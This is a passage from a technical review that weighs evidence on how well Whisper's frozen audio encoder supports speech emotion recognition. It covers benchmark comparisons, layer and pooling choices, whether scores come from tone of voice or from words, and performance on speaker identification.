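| CREMA-D | English, acted sentences | 76.8% | 74.5% |
| EMOVO | Italian, acted | 57.8% | 48.8% |
| ShEMO | Persian, radio plays | 80.2% | 71.7% |
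| MEAD | English, acted | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| EMNS | English, acted, one speaker | 69.7% | 84.0% |
| MELD | English, television | 31.5% | 28.2% |
| MSP-Podcast | English, podcasts | 22.2% | 18.6% |

Whisper falls furthest behind on EMNS, but that dataset has only one speaker, so the classifier was trained and tested on the same voice. The result is therefore little evidence of how well an encoder handles unfamiliar speakers. Whisper's weaker result on MEAD is harder to dismiss, because that dataset has 48 speakers.

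Ma, Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers on one of four datasets (IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE) and tested them on another. Whisper had the best score in 9 of the 12 pairings. Its average accuracy across all 12 was 47%, compared with 38% for WavLM-Large and 25% for guessing among the four emotions. Its best result, 67%, was between RAVDESS and SAVEE, two sets of clean recordings by actors.

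The test clips in this second experiment were unusually clear cases. To remove labelling errors, Ma, Chen and colleagues ran an existing emotion recogniser, emotion2vec, on the four datasets and kept only clips where its prediction matched the human label. This also removed clips that were correctly labelled but hard to classify, so accuracy on unfiltered speech would probably be lower. The filter is unlikely to have favoured Whisper, because emotion2vec, unlike Whisper, was developed through self-supervised training.

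### Size, languages and the last layer

Whisper's 4-point lead doesn't show that learning to transcribe prepares an encoder for emotion recognition better than self-supervised training does, because Whisper's encoder is also twice the size of the large self-supervised encoders. It has about 635 million parameters, compared with 315 million for the large ones and 95 million for the small ones. In EmoBox, accuracy on IEMOCAP was 3.5 points higher with HuBERT Large than with HuBERT Base, and 6.5 points higher with WavLM-Large than with WavLM Base. The larger versions also had more training data, so not all of these gains are due to size.

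Ma, Chen and colleagues suggest that Whisper may owe its success to its scale and to its training on many languages, whereas its rivals were trained on English. Their results partly support the language explanation. On the English datasets where Whisper beat WavLM-Large, it mostly did so by 2 to 6 points, compared with 9 points on the Italian EMOVO, 13 on the Mandarin MER2023 and 19 on the French Oréau, although Oréau has only 434 clips. But WavLM-Large was level or slightly ahead on both German datasets and 5 points ahead on the Greek one, so multilingual training can't fully explain the results.

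The choice of layer may have skewed the comparison more. Ma, Chen and colleagues left out wav2vec 2.0 Large because its last layer failed at emotion recognition on most of the datasets. But Shendabadi, Izadirad and colleagues (2026) report in *Speech Emotion Recognition Leveraging OpenAI's Whisper Representations and Attentive Pooling Methods* that a system using the encoder's intermediate layers and a more elaborate classifier reached 80.6% on ShEMO, about the same as Whisper large-v3's score in EmoBox. WavLM and HuBERT may also have scored lower because the comparison used only their last layers.

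EmoBox is good evidence for trying Whisper first when using only an encoder's last layer as ready-made input to a small emotion classifier. It can't show which encoder holds the most information about emotion. That would require testing every encoder with its best layer, or a weighted sum of its layers, and including a Whisper encoder of the same size as the others.

### Which layers, and which moments?

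Whisper's last layer is a reasonable choice for emotion recognition. Shendabadi and colleagues froze Whisper Tiny and Whisper Small and trained a classifier on each layer, for English (IEMOCAP) and Persian (ShEMO). Both datasets contain acted speech.

Their main interest was in pooling. A plain average gives every moment the same weight, although a speaker's anger may be obvious in one raised word and hardly audible in the rest of the sentence. Attention-based pooling learns which moments to weight more heavily. In the first of the two versions, a small network gives the vector $h_t$ at each time $t$ a score $e_t$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights $a_t$ that add up to one, and the pooled vector is the weighted average:

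$$e_t = w^\top \tanh(W h_t + b) + k, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_s \exp(e_s)}, \qquad p = \sum_t a_t\, V h_t .$$

Here $w$, $W$, $b$, $k$ and $V$ are learned. Several copies of this mechanism, called heads, run in parallel, so one can pick out a loud syllable while another picks out a pause.

In the second version, which Shendabadi and colleagues call QKV pooling (for query, key and value), the weights depend on the whole clip. The classifier takes the plain average of all the vectors and turns it into a query $q$. It then compares the query with a key $k_t$ computed from each moment, and the weights are the softmax of $q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key. The same sound can therefore count for more in a quiet clip than in a loud one.

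The table gives the unweighted accuracy for four of Whisper Small's 12 layers.

| Layer | IEMOCAP, average | IEMOCAP, attentive | IEMOCAP, QKV | ShEMO, average | ShEMO, attentive | ShEMO, QKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 65.0% | 64.4% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 70.2% | 68.7% | 70.6% | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| 12 | 70.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% | 81.7% | 79.8% | 81.4% |

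Accuracy climbs steeply through the first two thirds of the encoder and then levels off. On IEMOCAP, the last two layers are best. On ShEMO, layer 8 is best with all three kinds of pooling, and Shendabadi and colleagues point out that software using it can skip the last four layers. But with plain averaging, layer 8 beats layer 12 by only 0.8 points, and results varied by 4 to 6 points between groups of test speakers, so this isn't good evidence that Whisper processes emotion earlier in Persian than in English. The pattern is different for everyday sounds, where Gong and colleagues got much better results by adding earlier layers to the last one.

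On IEMOCAP, attentive pooling beats plain averaging by about 5 points at layer 1 but only about 2 at the last layer, and results vary by roughly 2 points between test groups. On ShEMO, it gains less than 1 point at layer 8, and plain averaging does best at layer 12. The main ShEMO results come from layer 8, which Shendabadi and colleagues could identify as the best layer only from the same test groups, so these results are slightly inflated. They argue plausibly that some moments reveal more emotion than others, but Whisper's output vectors can already draw on the whole clip, so averaging them loses less than averaging the sound itself would.

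Shendabadi and colleagues' results for Whisper Small aren't directly comparable with those Ma, Chen and colleagues got from the much larger Whisper large-v3 in EmoBox, because the two tests used different selections of the data. On ShEMO, Small scored 83.1%, which Shendabadi and colleagues present as a record, and large-v3 scored 80.2%. EmoBox has six emotions for ShEMO, but Shendabadi and colleagues dropped fear, the rarest, and their confusion matrices show only four. In an unweighted accuracy over six classes, a rare and difficult emotion makes up a sixth of the score, so removing it can easily add 3 points. On IEMOCAP, Small scored 73.0% and large-v3 scored 73.5%, but Shendabadi and colleagues used 2,793 improvised clips, about half of the 5,531 in EmoBox.

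Comparisons within the same study are safer. With plain averaging, Whisper Tiny's encoder reached 68.5% on IEMOCAP, about 2 points below Whisper Small's, which is 11 times as big. On ShEMO, Small led by 8 to 9 points, with most of the improvement in the less common emotions, happiness and sadness. Even the smallest Whisper encoder therefore carries a good deal of information about acted emotion.

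### Two reports that Whisper does badly

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict all this. In the first, *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM*, Thebaud, Lu and colleagues fed speech to a language model and asked it in writing for the speaker's emotion. They froze both the audio encoder and the language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They trained only a linear connector, which turned the averaged output of the encoder's last layer into an input the language model could take in place of a word. They counted an answer as correct if the generated text contained the right label.

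On IEMOCAP, WavLM-Large scored 65.0% in this system and Whisper large-v3 scored 53.5%. Both EmoBox and Thebaud and colleagues used the last layer of these two encoders on the same collection of recordings, so neither the layer nor the size of the encoder can explain the reversal. The biggest change was in the head, from EmoBox's small classifier to a frozen language model. Plain accuracy, the closer comparison, was about 4 points lower with the language model for WavLM-Large and about 19 points lower for Whisper.

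A frozen language model is an awkward way to measure what an encoder contains. When Thebaud and colleagues gave it Whisper's transcripts instead of audio vectors, with no trained connector, it named the right emotion 10.3% of the time. This is well below chance, so the model must often have answered with none of the four emotions, or with the wrong one far more often than chance would produce. With audio vectors, the connector must both extract the emotion and put it in a form that makes the language model write a particular word, and the results don't show which of these steps failed.

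But WavLM had the same difficulty and did much better, so something about Whisper's vectors must suit this set-up badly. Padding may be part of the problem. IEMOCAP's clips last about 4.6 seconds on average, and Whisper pads each one with silence to 30 seconds. Thebaud and colleagues don't mention removing the padding before averaging. If they left it in, about 85% of the averaged vectors represented silence. WavLM has no fixed window, so it doesn't need this padding. But padding can't be the full explanation, because Shendabadi and colleagues averaged all 1,500 vectors, padding included, and Whisper Small still reached 70.8%.

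Normalisation is a better candidate. Ma, Chen and colleagues rescaled the vectors before classifying them, as did Shendabadi and colleagues, but Thebaud and colleagues describe no such step. Li and colleagues' tests on everyday sounds showed that normalisation can have a large effect. Adding a normalisation step to the connector would be an easy way to test whether it matters here.

Thebaud and colleagues also tried the time-and-layer Transformer from Whisper-AT, which draws on all of Whisper's layers, and accuracy fell to 50.0%. The other layers may still contain information about emotion. Gong and colleagues had trained this Transformer to recognise sound events, and Thebaud and colleagues kept it frozen, so it may have discarded information that didn't help with that task.

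In the second report, *EMONET-VOICE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that off-the-shelf Whisper encoders "are not capable of reflecting on emotions". They base this on their first linear probes and two earlier papers. They give no scores for the probes and don't include unmodified Whisper in their results table, so readers can't judge how badly it failed or compare it with another encoder.

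Their benchmark also involves a very different task. It has 12,600 clips of synthetic speech in four languages, made by prompting an OpenAI audio model to perform like an actor at an audition. There are 40 categories, including bitterness, awe, concentration and sourness, and psychology graduates rated whether a given category was absent, mild or intense in a clip. The raters seldom agreed. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.14 overall and no higher than 0.27 for any single emotion. Schuhmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the emotions are subtle, and suggest that human agreement may limit how well machines can do in practice. If so, a poor score on these labels is weak evidence against an encoder. The best system they tested, their own, reached a correlation of only 0.42 with the human ratings.

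| | EmoBox | Thebaud and colleagues | EmoNet-Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper version | large-v3 | large-v3 | Small |
| Speech | Mostly acted | Acted | Synthetic, imitating actors |
| Emotions | 3 to 12, depending on the dataset | 4 | 40, with degrees of intensity |
| Head on unmodified Whisper | Small trained classifier | Linear connector to a frozen language model | Linear probe |
| Result for unmodified Whisper | 73.5% on IEMOCAP | 53.5% on IEMOCAP | No score given |

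Whisper's size doesn't justify the EmoNet-Voice claim, since Small and even Tiny do well on four acted emotions. The labels probably explain most of the disagreement. Telling anger from sadness is much easier than rating the intensity of contemplation, and all seven systems that Schuhmann and colleagues compared did far better on emotions such as anger and teasing than on concentration or numbness. Later in the paper, they make the narrower claim that recognisers such as Whisper can't yet represent "nuanced" emotions, which is compatible with EmoBox.

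Schuhmann and colleagues' own successful system also doesn't show how much information about emotion was missing from Whisper's original encoder. They trained the encoder further on emotional speech, froze it, and added a separate head of 74 or 148 million parameters for each of the 40 emotions. Each head received all 1,500 output vectors without pooling, because this worked better than every kind of pooling they tried. The heads are therefore far more powerful than a linear probe. Schuhmann and colleagues don't report results for the same heads on the original encoder, which would provide the needed comparison.

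### From actors to podcasts

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from acted speech. In *What Does it Take to Generalize SER Model Across Datasets?*, Ibrahim, Shehata and colleagues (2024) distinguish acted recordings, in which performers simulate an emotion on request, from elicited ones, in which researchers set up a situation to provoke a real response, and natural ones, which come from everyday life. At least 25 of EmoBox's 32 datasets are acted. MELD's clips are also scripted performances, since they come from the sitcom *Friends*, although Ma, Chen and colleagues call the dataset spontaneous. The clips have more noise and more natural timing than studio recordings.

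MSP-Podcast is the main collection of spontaneous speech in EmoBox, with 73,042 clips from 1,273 speakers. Whisper also came first there, but its unweighted accuracy was only 22.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight emotions. Its plain accuracy was higher, at 44.1%, but may be less informative. In a later version of the dataset, 45% of the training clips with one of the eight labels are neutral. If the proportions were similar in the version EmoBox used, a program that always answered "neutral" would have done about as well. Whisper beat WavLM-Large on podcasts by a small margin, and both classifiers were poor.

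More acted data may not fix this. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned all of Whisper Base, including the decoder, on 11 English datasets, first one at a time and then all together, using the four most common emotions. They tested mostly on speakers kept out of training. When they balanced the combined set by cutting every emotion to the same number of clips, average accuracy hardly changed, at about 76% either way. However, accuracy rose on all seven collections of isolated acted sentences and fell on all four datasets drawn from dialogue, film, television or online video: MELD fell from 63.0% to 51.2%, EmoFilm from 82.2% to 67.5%, ASVP-ESD from 84.7% to 79.1% and IEMOCAP from 72.4% to 67.8%. With so few test speakers, any one of these changes could be due to chance, but together they suggest that isolated acted sentences teach a model cues that don't carry over to less controlled speech.

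The largest recent test on spontaneous speech was a 2025 competition that drew 93 research teams, all working with MSP-Podcast (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*). *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), a thesis that uses the competition as its test, lists difficulties including background noise, the variety of speakers and the very uneven mix of emotions. The labels are also uncertain, because the raters, at least five per clip, could not agree on an emotion for 19% of the training clips. The organisers kept the test labels secret and balanced the test set, with 400 clips for each of eight emotions, although the training set had 26 neutral clips for every fearful one.

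In one task, teams named the emotion. In the other, they predicted three ratings on a scale from 1 to 7: arousal (how intense the emotion is), valence (how positive) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). The score for the ratings was the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between predictions $x$ and human ratings $y$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. It is 1 for perfect predictions. Unlike ordinary correlation, it drops if the predictions are consistently too high or too closely bunched.

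Whisper was part of the winning entry for the ratings. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) averaged the predictions of two systems. One was a WavLM-Large fine-tuned to predict the speaker's gender as well as the ratings. The other combined the last layer of a frozen Whisper large-v3 with features that RoBERTa, a language model, computed from the transcript. The averaged predictions scored 0.608, against 0.580 for the organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned WavLM-Large.

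Other leading entries also combined models. *MEDUSA* (2025), which won the emotion-naming task, is a multimodal system trained in several stages. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *ABHINAYA*, combined self-supervised speech encoders with language models for speech and for text. The system in *Lessons Learnt*, which paired WavLM with RoBERTa, had the best valence score, 0.695. Naini and colleagues single out the combination of audio and text models as especially effective. Because the leading entries combined models, the challenge is hard to use as a test of any one encoder.

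Decisions about data mattered at least as much as the choice of encoder. Lertpetchpun and colleagues raised the average score of their WavLM and text system on validation clips from 0.600 to 0.659 just by training on equal numbers of clips for each emotion. Almost all the improvement was in valence. Adding the text features had raised the average score by 0.019.

Their results can't show which encoder is better for spontaneous speech, because they fully fine-tuned WavLM and used a weighted sum of its layers, but froze Whisper and used only its last layer. They also don't report a test score for the Whisper system alone. Averaging two different systems often helps even when one is clearly weaker, so Whisper's place in the winning pair shows only that the two systems made some different errors. Lertpetchpun and colleagues say they couldn't work out which of their choices had helped most, because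 the organisers accepted only one submission a week.

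## Does the encoder capture the tone of voice, or only the words?

Some of the Whisper encoder's performance on emotion recognition may come from the words, since angry people tend to say angry things. A classifier trained on the encoder's output could learn which words go with anger without using the tone of voice. Three invented clips show the problem.

| Clip | Words | Tone | Answer from the words alone | Answer from the tone alone |
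|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I got the job" | Cheerful | Happy | Happy |
| B | "I got the job" | Miserable | Happy | Sad |
| C | "My dog died" | Miserable | Sad | Sad |

Clips A and B have the same words in two tones, so a classifier that uses only words has to give them the same answer. A classifier that uses only tone can't tell B from C, which has different words in the same tone. In ordinary conversation, words and tone mostly agree, as they do in A and C, so both classifiers would do well and the experimenter couldn't tell from the score which kind they had built. Clips like B, where words and tone conflict, would show the difference, but they are rare unless somebody records them on purpose.

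### Same sentences, different emotions

Two standard emotion datasets consist of such deliberate recordings. For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, Livingstone and Russo (2018) had 24 professional actors say "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" in eight emotions. Both sentences have seven syllables, and their words are about equally common and familiar. CREMA-D, which Livingstone and Russo also describe, has 91 actors, 12 sentences and six emotions.

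In a dataset like this, knowing the sentence doesn't help anyone guess the emotion:

$$P(\text{emotion} \mid \text{sentence}) \approx P(\text{emotion}).$$

A classifier given only a perfect transcript would therefore score at chance, which is 12.5% on RAVDESS and 17% on CREMA-D if every emotion counts equally. Whisper large-v3 scored 76.8% on CREMA-D in EmoBox, and nearly all of the 60 points above chance must come from the voice.

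"The voice" here includes loudness, speed, sobs and sharp breaths. Some of these cues, such as loudness, are crude. Livingstone and Russo set the microphone level for each actor in RAVDESS using a few very angry performances, so the recordings should preserve differences in loudness between emotions. Martel and colleagues found that Whisper's vectors record loudness accurately, and a classifier could partly succeed on RAVDESS using little else.

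Actors' performances may also follow conventions that a classifier can learn. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that people who heard only the audio of CREMA-D named the intended emotion 40.9% of the time. Whisper's classifier scored much higher, but unlike the listeners, it had been trained on thousands of labelled clips from the same collection. Its score is good evidence that the vectors contain tone, but weaker evidence that it would recognize a stranger's tone on the telephone.

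Acted datasets don't always use the same sentences for every emotion. In eNTERFACE'05, each of the six emotions has its own five sentences, so a speech recogniser could identify nearly every emotion by looking up the transcribed sentence in a table, without using the tone of voice.

### Speaking style, layer by layer

The most direct test of tone in Whisper's own encoder uses a third collection, Expresso, in which speakers say the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) froze Whisper large-v2, averaged each layer's vectors over time and trained a linear probe to identify the style. They trained on three speakers and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four.

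Accuracy was 50.0% at the first layer, 78.1% near the middle, 83.5% at layer 24 and 81.6% at the last of the 32 layers. Chance is 14.3%. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points, and almost all of that gain remained at the last layer, whose output goes to the decoder. If training for transcription had stripped tone from the vectors, accuracy should have fallen with depth.

Four speakers is a very small sample. Whispering and laughing are probably easier to detect than sadness, and they change the sound of the words so much that a recogniser may need to represent them to transcribe correctly. The result is therefore stronger evidence about speaking style than about emotion.

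Koduru and colleagues also report that Whisper's representations of a set of sentences are arranged in nearly the same way across different styles. They measured this with centered kernel alignment, where 1 means an identical arrangement, and Whisper's values were about 0.99 at the last layer. But the calculation first subtracts each style's average vector. If whispering shifted every sentence's vector by the same amount in the same direction, the measure would still be 1, even though a linear probe could easily detect the whispering. The two results are consistent if Whisper arranges clips mainly by their words and adds style as a roughly constant shift.

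*WHISTRESS* (2025), a paper on detecting stressed words, used a separate model to predict pitch and energy from each layer of Whisper's encoder on part of CREMA-D. The errors were larger in the deeper layers, so the encoder appears to lose detail about pitch at each moment even as it makes the overall manner of speaking easier to detect. That would suit emotion recognition reasonably well, since a label such as "sad" describes a whole utterance.

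In *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) tested whether hand-built measurements of the voice add anything to an encoder. They trained detectors to recognise when a speaker has finished a turn, with and without 41 features such as pitch, energy and speaking rate. The score was the probability that a detector ranks a true turn ending above another moment. On a public set of conversations, adding the features to the spectrogram raised the score from 0.763 to 0.848, but adding them to the last layer of Whisper Small didn't improve it.

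That last figure is weak evidence, because the detector already scored 0.995 without the features. The earliest Whisper output is a better test, because the detector scored only 0.897 there, and the features added 0.046. Sharon and colleagues then shifted the features in time, so that they still described the speaker but no longer lined up with the end of the turn. The shifted features helped almost as much, and only 0.001 of the gain depended on timing. Whisper's vectors apparently already contained any information the features carried about the moment a turn ends. Sharon and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of emotion.

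### When a transcript is enough

This evidence shows that a classifier could get tone from Whisper's encoder. But classifiers learn to use whichever cue is easiest, so one trained on conversation may rely on the words instead.

Words are at least as useful as audio for recognising emotion in television dialogue. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) compares two emotion recognisers on MELD, a dataset of clips from *Friends*. The first fed the audio to XLS-R, a frozen self-supervised speech encoder with about 2 billion parameters. The second transcribed each clip with Whisper large-v3 and fed only the text to DeBERTa, a frozen language model. Both used the same small classifier, and Combei chose the layer of each frozen model that did best on separate development clips.

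| Input to the classifier | Weighted F1 on MELD |
|---|---|
| Audio, through XLS-R | 49.3% |
| Whisper's transcript, through DeBERTa | 51.5% |
| Human transcript | 60.9% |

Weighted F1 counts common emotions more heavily than rare ones. Combei doesn't say which part of MELD the last figure comes from, so it may not be directly comparable with the other two.

The 2-point advantage for text is too small to matter much, but a system with no access to the voice should have done far worse if tone were the main cue. The "acoustic" and "lexical" systems are also not fully separate, because XLS-R could have used the words in the audio, and question marks and exclamation marks in a transcript carry a little of the tone. Combei points out that the text method would fail on RAVDESS, where the same sentence has many different labels.

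This comparison did not include Whisper's encoder. The encoder did modestly better than guessing on MELD in EmoBox, but we can't tell from the score alone whether that margin came largely from words, from tone or from both.

### Emotion in a flat voice

One way to separate the two cues in natural speech is to keep the words and remove the tone. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, did this with versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that they had fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast to predict arousal, dominance and valence. Valence had long been the hardest of the three to predict from audio. The best model reached a concordance correlation of 0.638 for valence and 0.744 for arousal, according to *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024).

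Wagner and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to use the words. They had a speech synthesiser read transcripts of the test clips in a neutral voice and ran the synthetic speech through the same models. The models that predicted valence best from the real recordings also predicted it best from the synthetic ones.

*Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that used openly available tools, reported how much of each score remained in the flat voice.

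| Model, tested on the flat voice | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers fine-tuned | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |
| Transformer layers frozen | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

When tested on synthesised speech made from automatic transcripts, the fine-tuned model lost nearly all its ability to predict arousal and dominance, so it must have been getting those from the voice. It kept well over half of its valence score, and the words may contribute even more than this suggests, because about one in three words in the transcripts was wrong.

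The model processed the words only shallowly. On a valence scale from 0 to 1, its predictions averaged 0.395 for flat readings of sentences like "That was a dreadful flight" and 0.692 for those with words like "excellent". But adding "not" tended to lower the prediction even for negative sentences, where it should have raised it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that clips with negations had slightly lower valence labels in the training data, and suggest that the model learned to associate negation with lower valence.

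The row for the frozen model is the most relevant to Whisper, since most of Whisper's emotion results come from frozen encoders. With its original weights, wav2vec 2.0 gave the classifier almost no usable information about the sentiment of the words. This result from one model doesn't show that other frozen encoders avoid the confound, or that Whisper's scores reflect tone.

But Whisper, unlike wav2vec 2.0, was trained on transcripts, so a small classifier may be able to pick out emotional words much more easily from its encoder's output. Neither group ran the flat-voice test on Whisper. It would be easy to train a classifier on the frozen encoder with real podcast clips, then test it on neutral synthetic readings of the transcripts. Any accuracy above chance would come from the words.

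Wagner and colleagues also warn about IEMOCAP, where some of the dialogue is scripted. If different actors perform the same script, a held-out speaker's scripted lines still appear in the training data, and a model can learn which line goes with which emotion.

### What retraining for tone reveals about the original

Another approach is to train Whisper to preserve tone and measure the improvement. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhisperPro, a version of Whisper large-v3 for use with language models. It has to transcribe speech while also supplying enough information to rebuild the sound.

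1. The encoder and decoder process the clip as usual and produce a transcript.
2. For each token of text, the system takes the vector from the 16th of the decoder's 32 layers. Cui and colleagues call these vectors prosody embeddings.
3. An added network tries to reconstruct the clip's spectrogram from the transcript and these vectors.
4. Training minimises the sum of the transcription error and the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASR}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{mel}}$, with $\lambda = 1$.

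The transcript alone doesn't show how loud or high-pitched the voice was, so that information must come from the vectors. The training data were 960 hours of audiobooks and 40 hours of synthetic speech. Cui and colleagues then trained small probes on the vectors from the same decoder layer in both models. The table gives accuracy with a linear probe before the slash and with a two-layer probe after it.

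| What the probe predicts | Original Whisper large-v3 | WhisperPro |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (RAVDESS) | 33.8% / 41.0% | 53.5% / 69.6% |
| Speaker (VoxCeleb1) | 38.8% / 60.7% | 79.3% / 87.8% |
| Pitch, in ten bands | 27.5% / 34.1% | 46.8% / 50.3% |
| Energy, in ten bands | 14.6% / 18.4% | 30.8% / 36.6% |

The large gains show that the original model's decoder vectors lacked a good deal of information about the voice, or held it in a form that a small probe couldn't extract. They don't show that the encoder lacked this information, because retraining could have either added it to the encoder's output or trained the decoder to pass on what was already there.

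The energy scores suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. The original Whisper barely beat the 10% expected from guessing, yet Martel and colleagues could predict loudness almost perfectly from the encoder's last layer. The two tests used different recordings and targets, but a difference that large suggests the decoder drops information that the encoder has kept. That would be unsurprising, since the decoder's job is to choose the next piece of text. The 33.8% for emotion is therefore a poor estimate of what the encoder contains.

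Accuracy on RAVDESS using the middle of Whisper's decoder is still well above the 13% or so that guessing the same emotion every time would score. Since the actors read the same script for each emotion, the words don't reveal the answer, so even the middle of the decoder must carry some information about tone of voice.

The experiment leaves uncertain how much the reconstruction task improves emotion recognition. Cui and colleagues split the RAVDESS clips at random, without keeping each actor's clips together, so the probes could learn how a particular actor sounds when angry. WhisperPro's vectors identify speakers far better than the original Whisper's, which could have inflated its emotion score. Cui and colleagues also didn't compare WhisperPro with a Whisper model trained further on the same recordings for transcription alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

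The same paper contains an example of the confound. Cui and colleagues trained a language model on WhisperPro's transcripts, with and without the prosody embeddings, and tested it on AIR-Bench, a set of questions about recordings. Without the embeddings, its accuracy at recognising the speaker's gender fell from 88.6% to 38.3%. On emotion, it fell only from 60.5% to 54.1%, so most of that score was available from the text.

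### How much of the score belongs to tone?

The answer depends on how the actors or speakers came by their words. The scores below are Whisper large-v3's from EmoBox.

| Speech | Dataset | Whisper | Chance | How much of the margin comes from tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentences | CREMA-D | 76.8% | 17% | Practically all |
| Acted dialogue | IEMOCAP | 73.5% | 25% | Probably a large part, but nobody has measured it |
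| Television | MELD | 31.5% | 14% | Unknown, and words could supply much of it |
| Podcasts | MSP-Podcast | 22.2% | 12.5% | Unknown, and the margin is small |

The evidence that Whisper's encoder captures tone in acted dialogue is indirect. In EmoBox's cross-dataset tests, Whisper scored 67% when trained on one of RAVDESS and SAVEE and tested on the other, where guessing gives 25%. RAVDESS has only two sentences, so a classifier can't learn emotional words from it or rely on them when tested on it. Tone learned from one set of actors therefore carries over to another, at least on clear recordings. Shendabadi and colleagues used only the improvised clips in IEMOCAP and still got about 73% from Whisper Small, so the scripted lines are not the main explanation for Whisper's score on that dataset. But improvising actors choose words to suit the emotion, so some of that 73% may still come from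 the words.

There is no such argument for television and podcasts. It may not make sense to split the score into shares for words and tone, because when both indicate the same emotion, a classifier could be right with either one alone.

A better test would combine fixed words with natural delivery. Busso and colleagues (2017) designed the MSP-IMPROV dataset for this purpose. For each target sentence, they wrote several scenarios meant to provoke different emotions and had actors improvise each scene until the sentence came up. A frozen Whisper encoder that did well on those sentences would have to be capturing tone, and the tone would be closer to that of real conversation than in CREMA-D.

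## Which other tasks does the encoder serve well or badly?

Whisper's encoder does best on tasks that depend on which words or which language someone is speaking, and worst on telling many speakers apart and naming musical notes. Chemudupati and colleagues tested Whisper on four speech tasks from the SUPERB benchmark in 2023, each chosen for a different kind of information:

- Keyword spotting: which of ten commands a clip contains, or whether it contains silence or some other word.
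- Intent classification: the action, object and location in a spoken instruction, such as an order to turn on the kitchen lights.
- Emotion recognition: IEMOCAP's four usual emotions.
- Speaker identification: which of 1,251 people is talking, in recordings from a dataset called VoxCeleb1.

They used the English-only Whisper Base with SUPERB's small heads, first keeping Whisper frozen and then fine-tuning all of it. The other models in the table are all frozen.

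| Model | Keywords | Intent | Emotion | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 96.2% | 92.4% | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| HuBERT Base | 96.3% | 98.3% | 64.9% | 81.4% |
| WavLM Base+ | 97.4% | 99.0% | 68.7% | 89.4% |
| Whisper Base, frozen | 97.6% | 95.2% | 65.0% | 7.6% |
| Whisper Base, fine-tuned | 95.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% | 84.9% |

Frozen Whisper was slightly ahead of the other models at recognizing keywords, about 4 points behind the best model on intent and emotion, and close to useless at recognizing speakers. Fine-tuning fixed most of the speaker recognition problem and put Whisper first on intent and emotion. Chemudupati and colleagues conclude that Whisper's representations are not universal, but that a fine-tuned Whisper beats the best self-supervised models on most of the tasks. The second conclusion rests on an unfair comparison, because the self-supervised models were not fine-tuned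 and might also have improved.

They then added background noise, room echo or both to the test clips, keeping Whisper frozen. In noise, Whisper's emotion-recognition accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.2%. That is a relative drop of 1.2%, compared with 19.0% for WavLM Base+ and 11.5% for a version of HuBERT trained to resist noise. Whisper's robustness to noise therefore extends to at least one task besides transcription.

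Echo, however, cut Whisper's accuracy on emotion recognition to 45.2%, and noise and echo together cut it to 38.2%. With both, WavLM Base+ scored only 27.1%, where guessing would give 25%. On intent recognition, echo alone hurt Whisper slightly more than it hurt WavLM Base+.

### Who is speaking?

The 7.6% result for speakers may not describe Whisper's encoder. When describing their training set-up, Chemudupati and colleagues write that they gave the heads a weighted sum of the decoder's hidden states. Cui and colleagues' probes suggest that the decoder drops information about the voice that the encoder keeps. Using the decoder's states should therefore improve the keyword results and worsen the speaker results, which matches the table.

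The encoder does better when tested by itself. In X-ARES, the benchmark of 22 tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear layer on Whisper Base's encoder, and it identified the right speaker in VoxCeleb1 38.8% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for guessing. But the general audio encoder Dasheng reached 78.0% under the same conditions, so Whisper is still a poor choice for this task with only a linear layer.

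Results differ with a larger head. *Whisper-SV* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studied speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, and measured the equal error rate. A verification system accepts a pair if its similarity score is above a threshold, and raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. It is 50% for guessing and 0% for a perfect system.

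Their method has three steps.

1. They froze the encoder of Whisper large-v2 and trained a separate speaker-recognition network on the output of each layer from the 11th to the 32nd.
2. They kept the four layers with the lowest errors. On all three of their datasets, the best layers were between the 17th and the 23rd.
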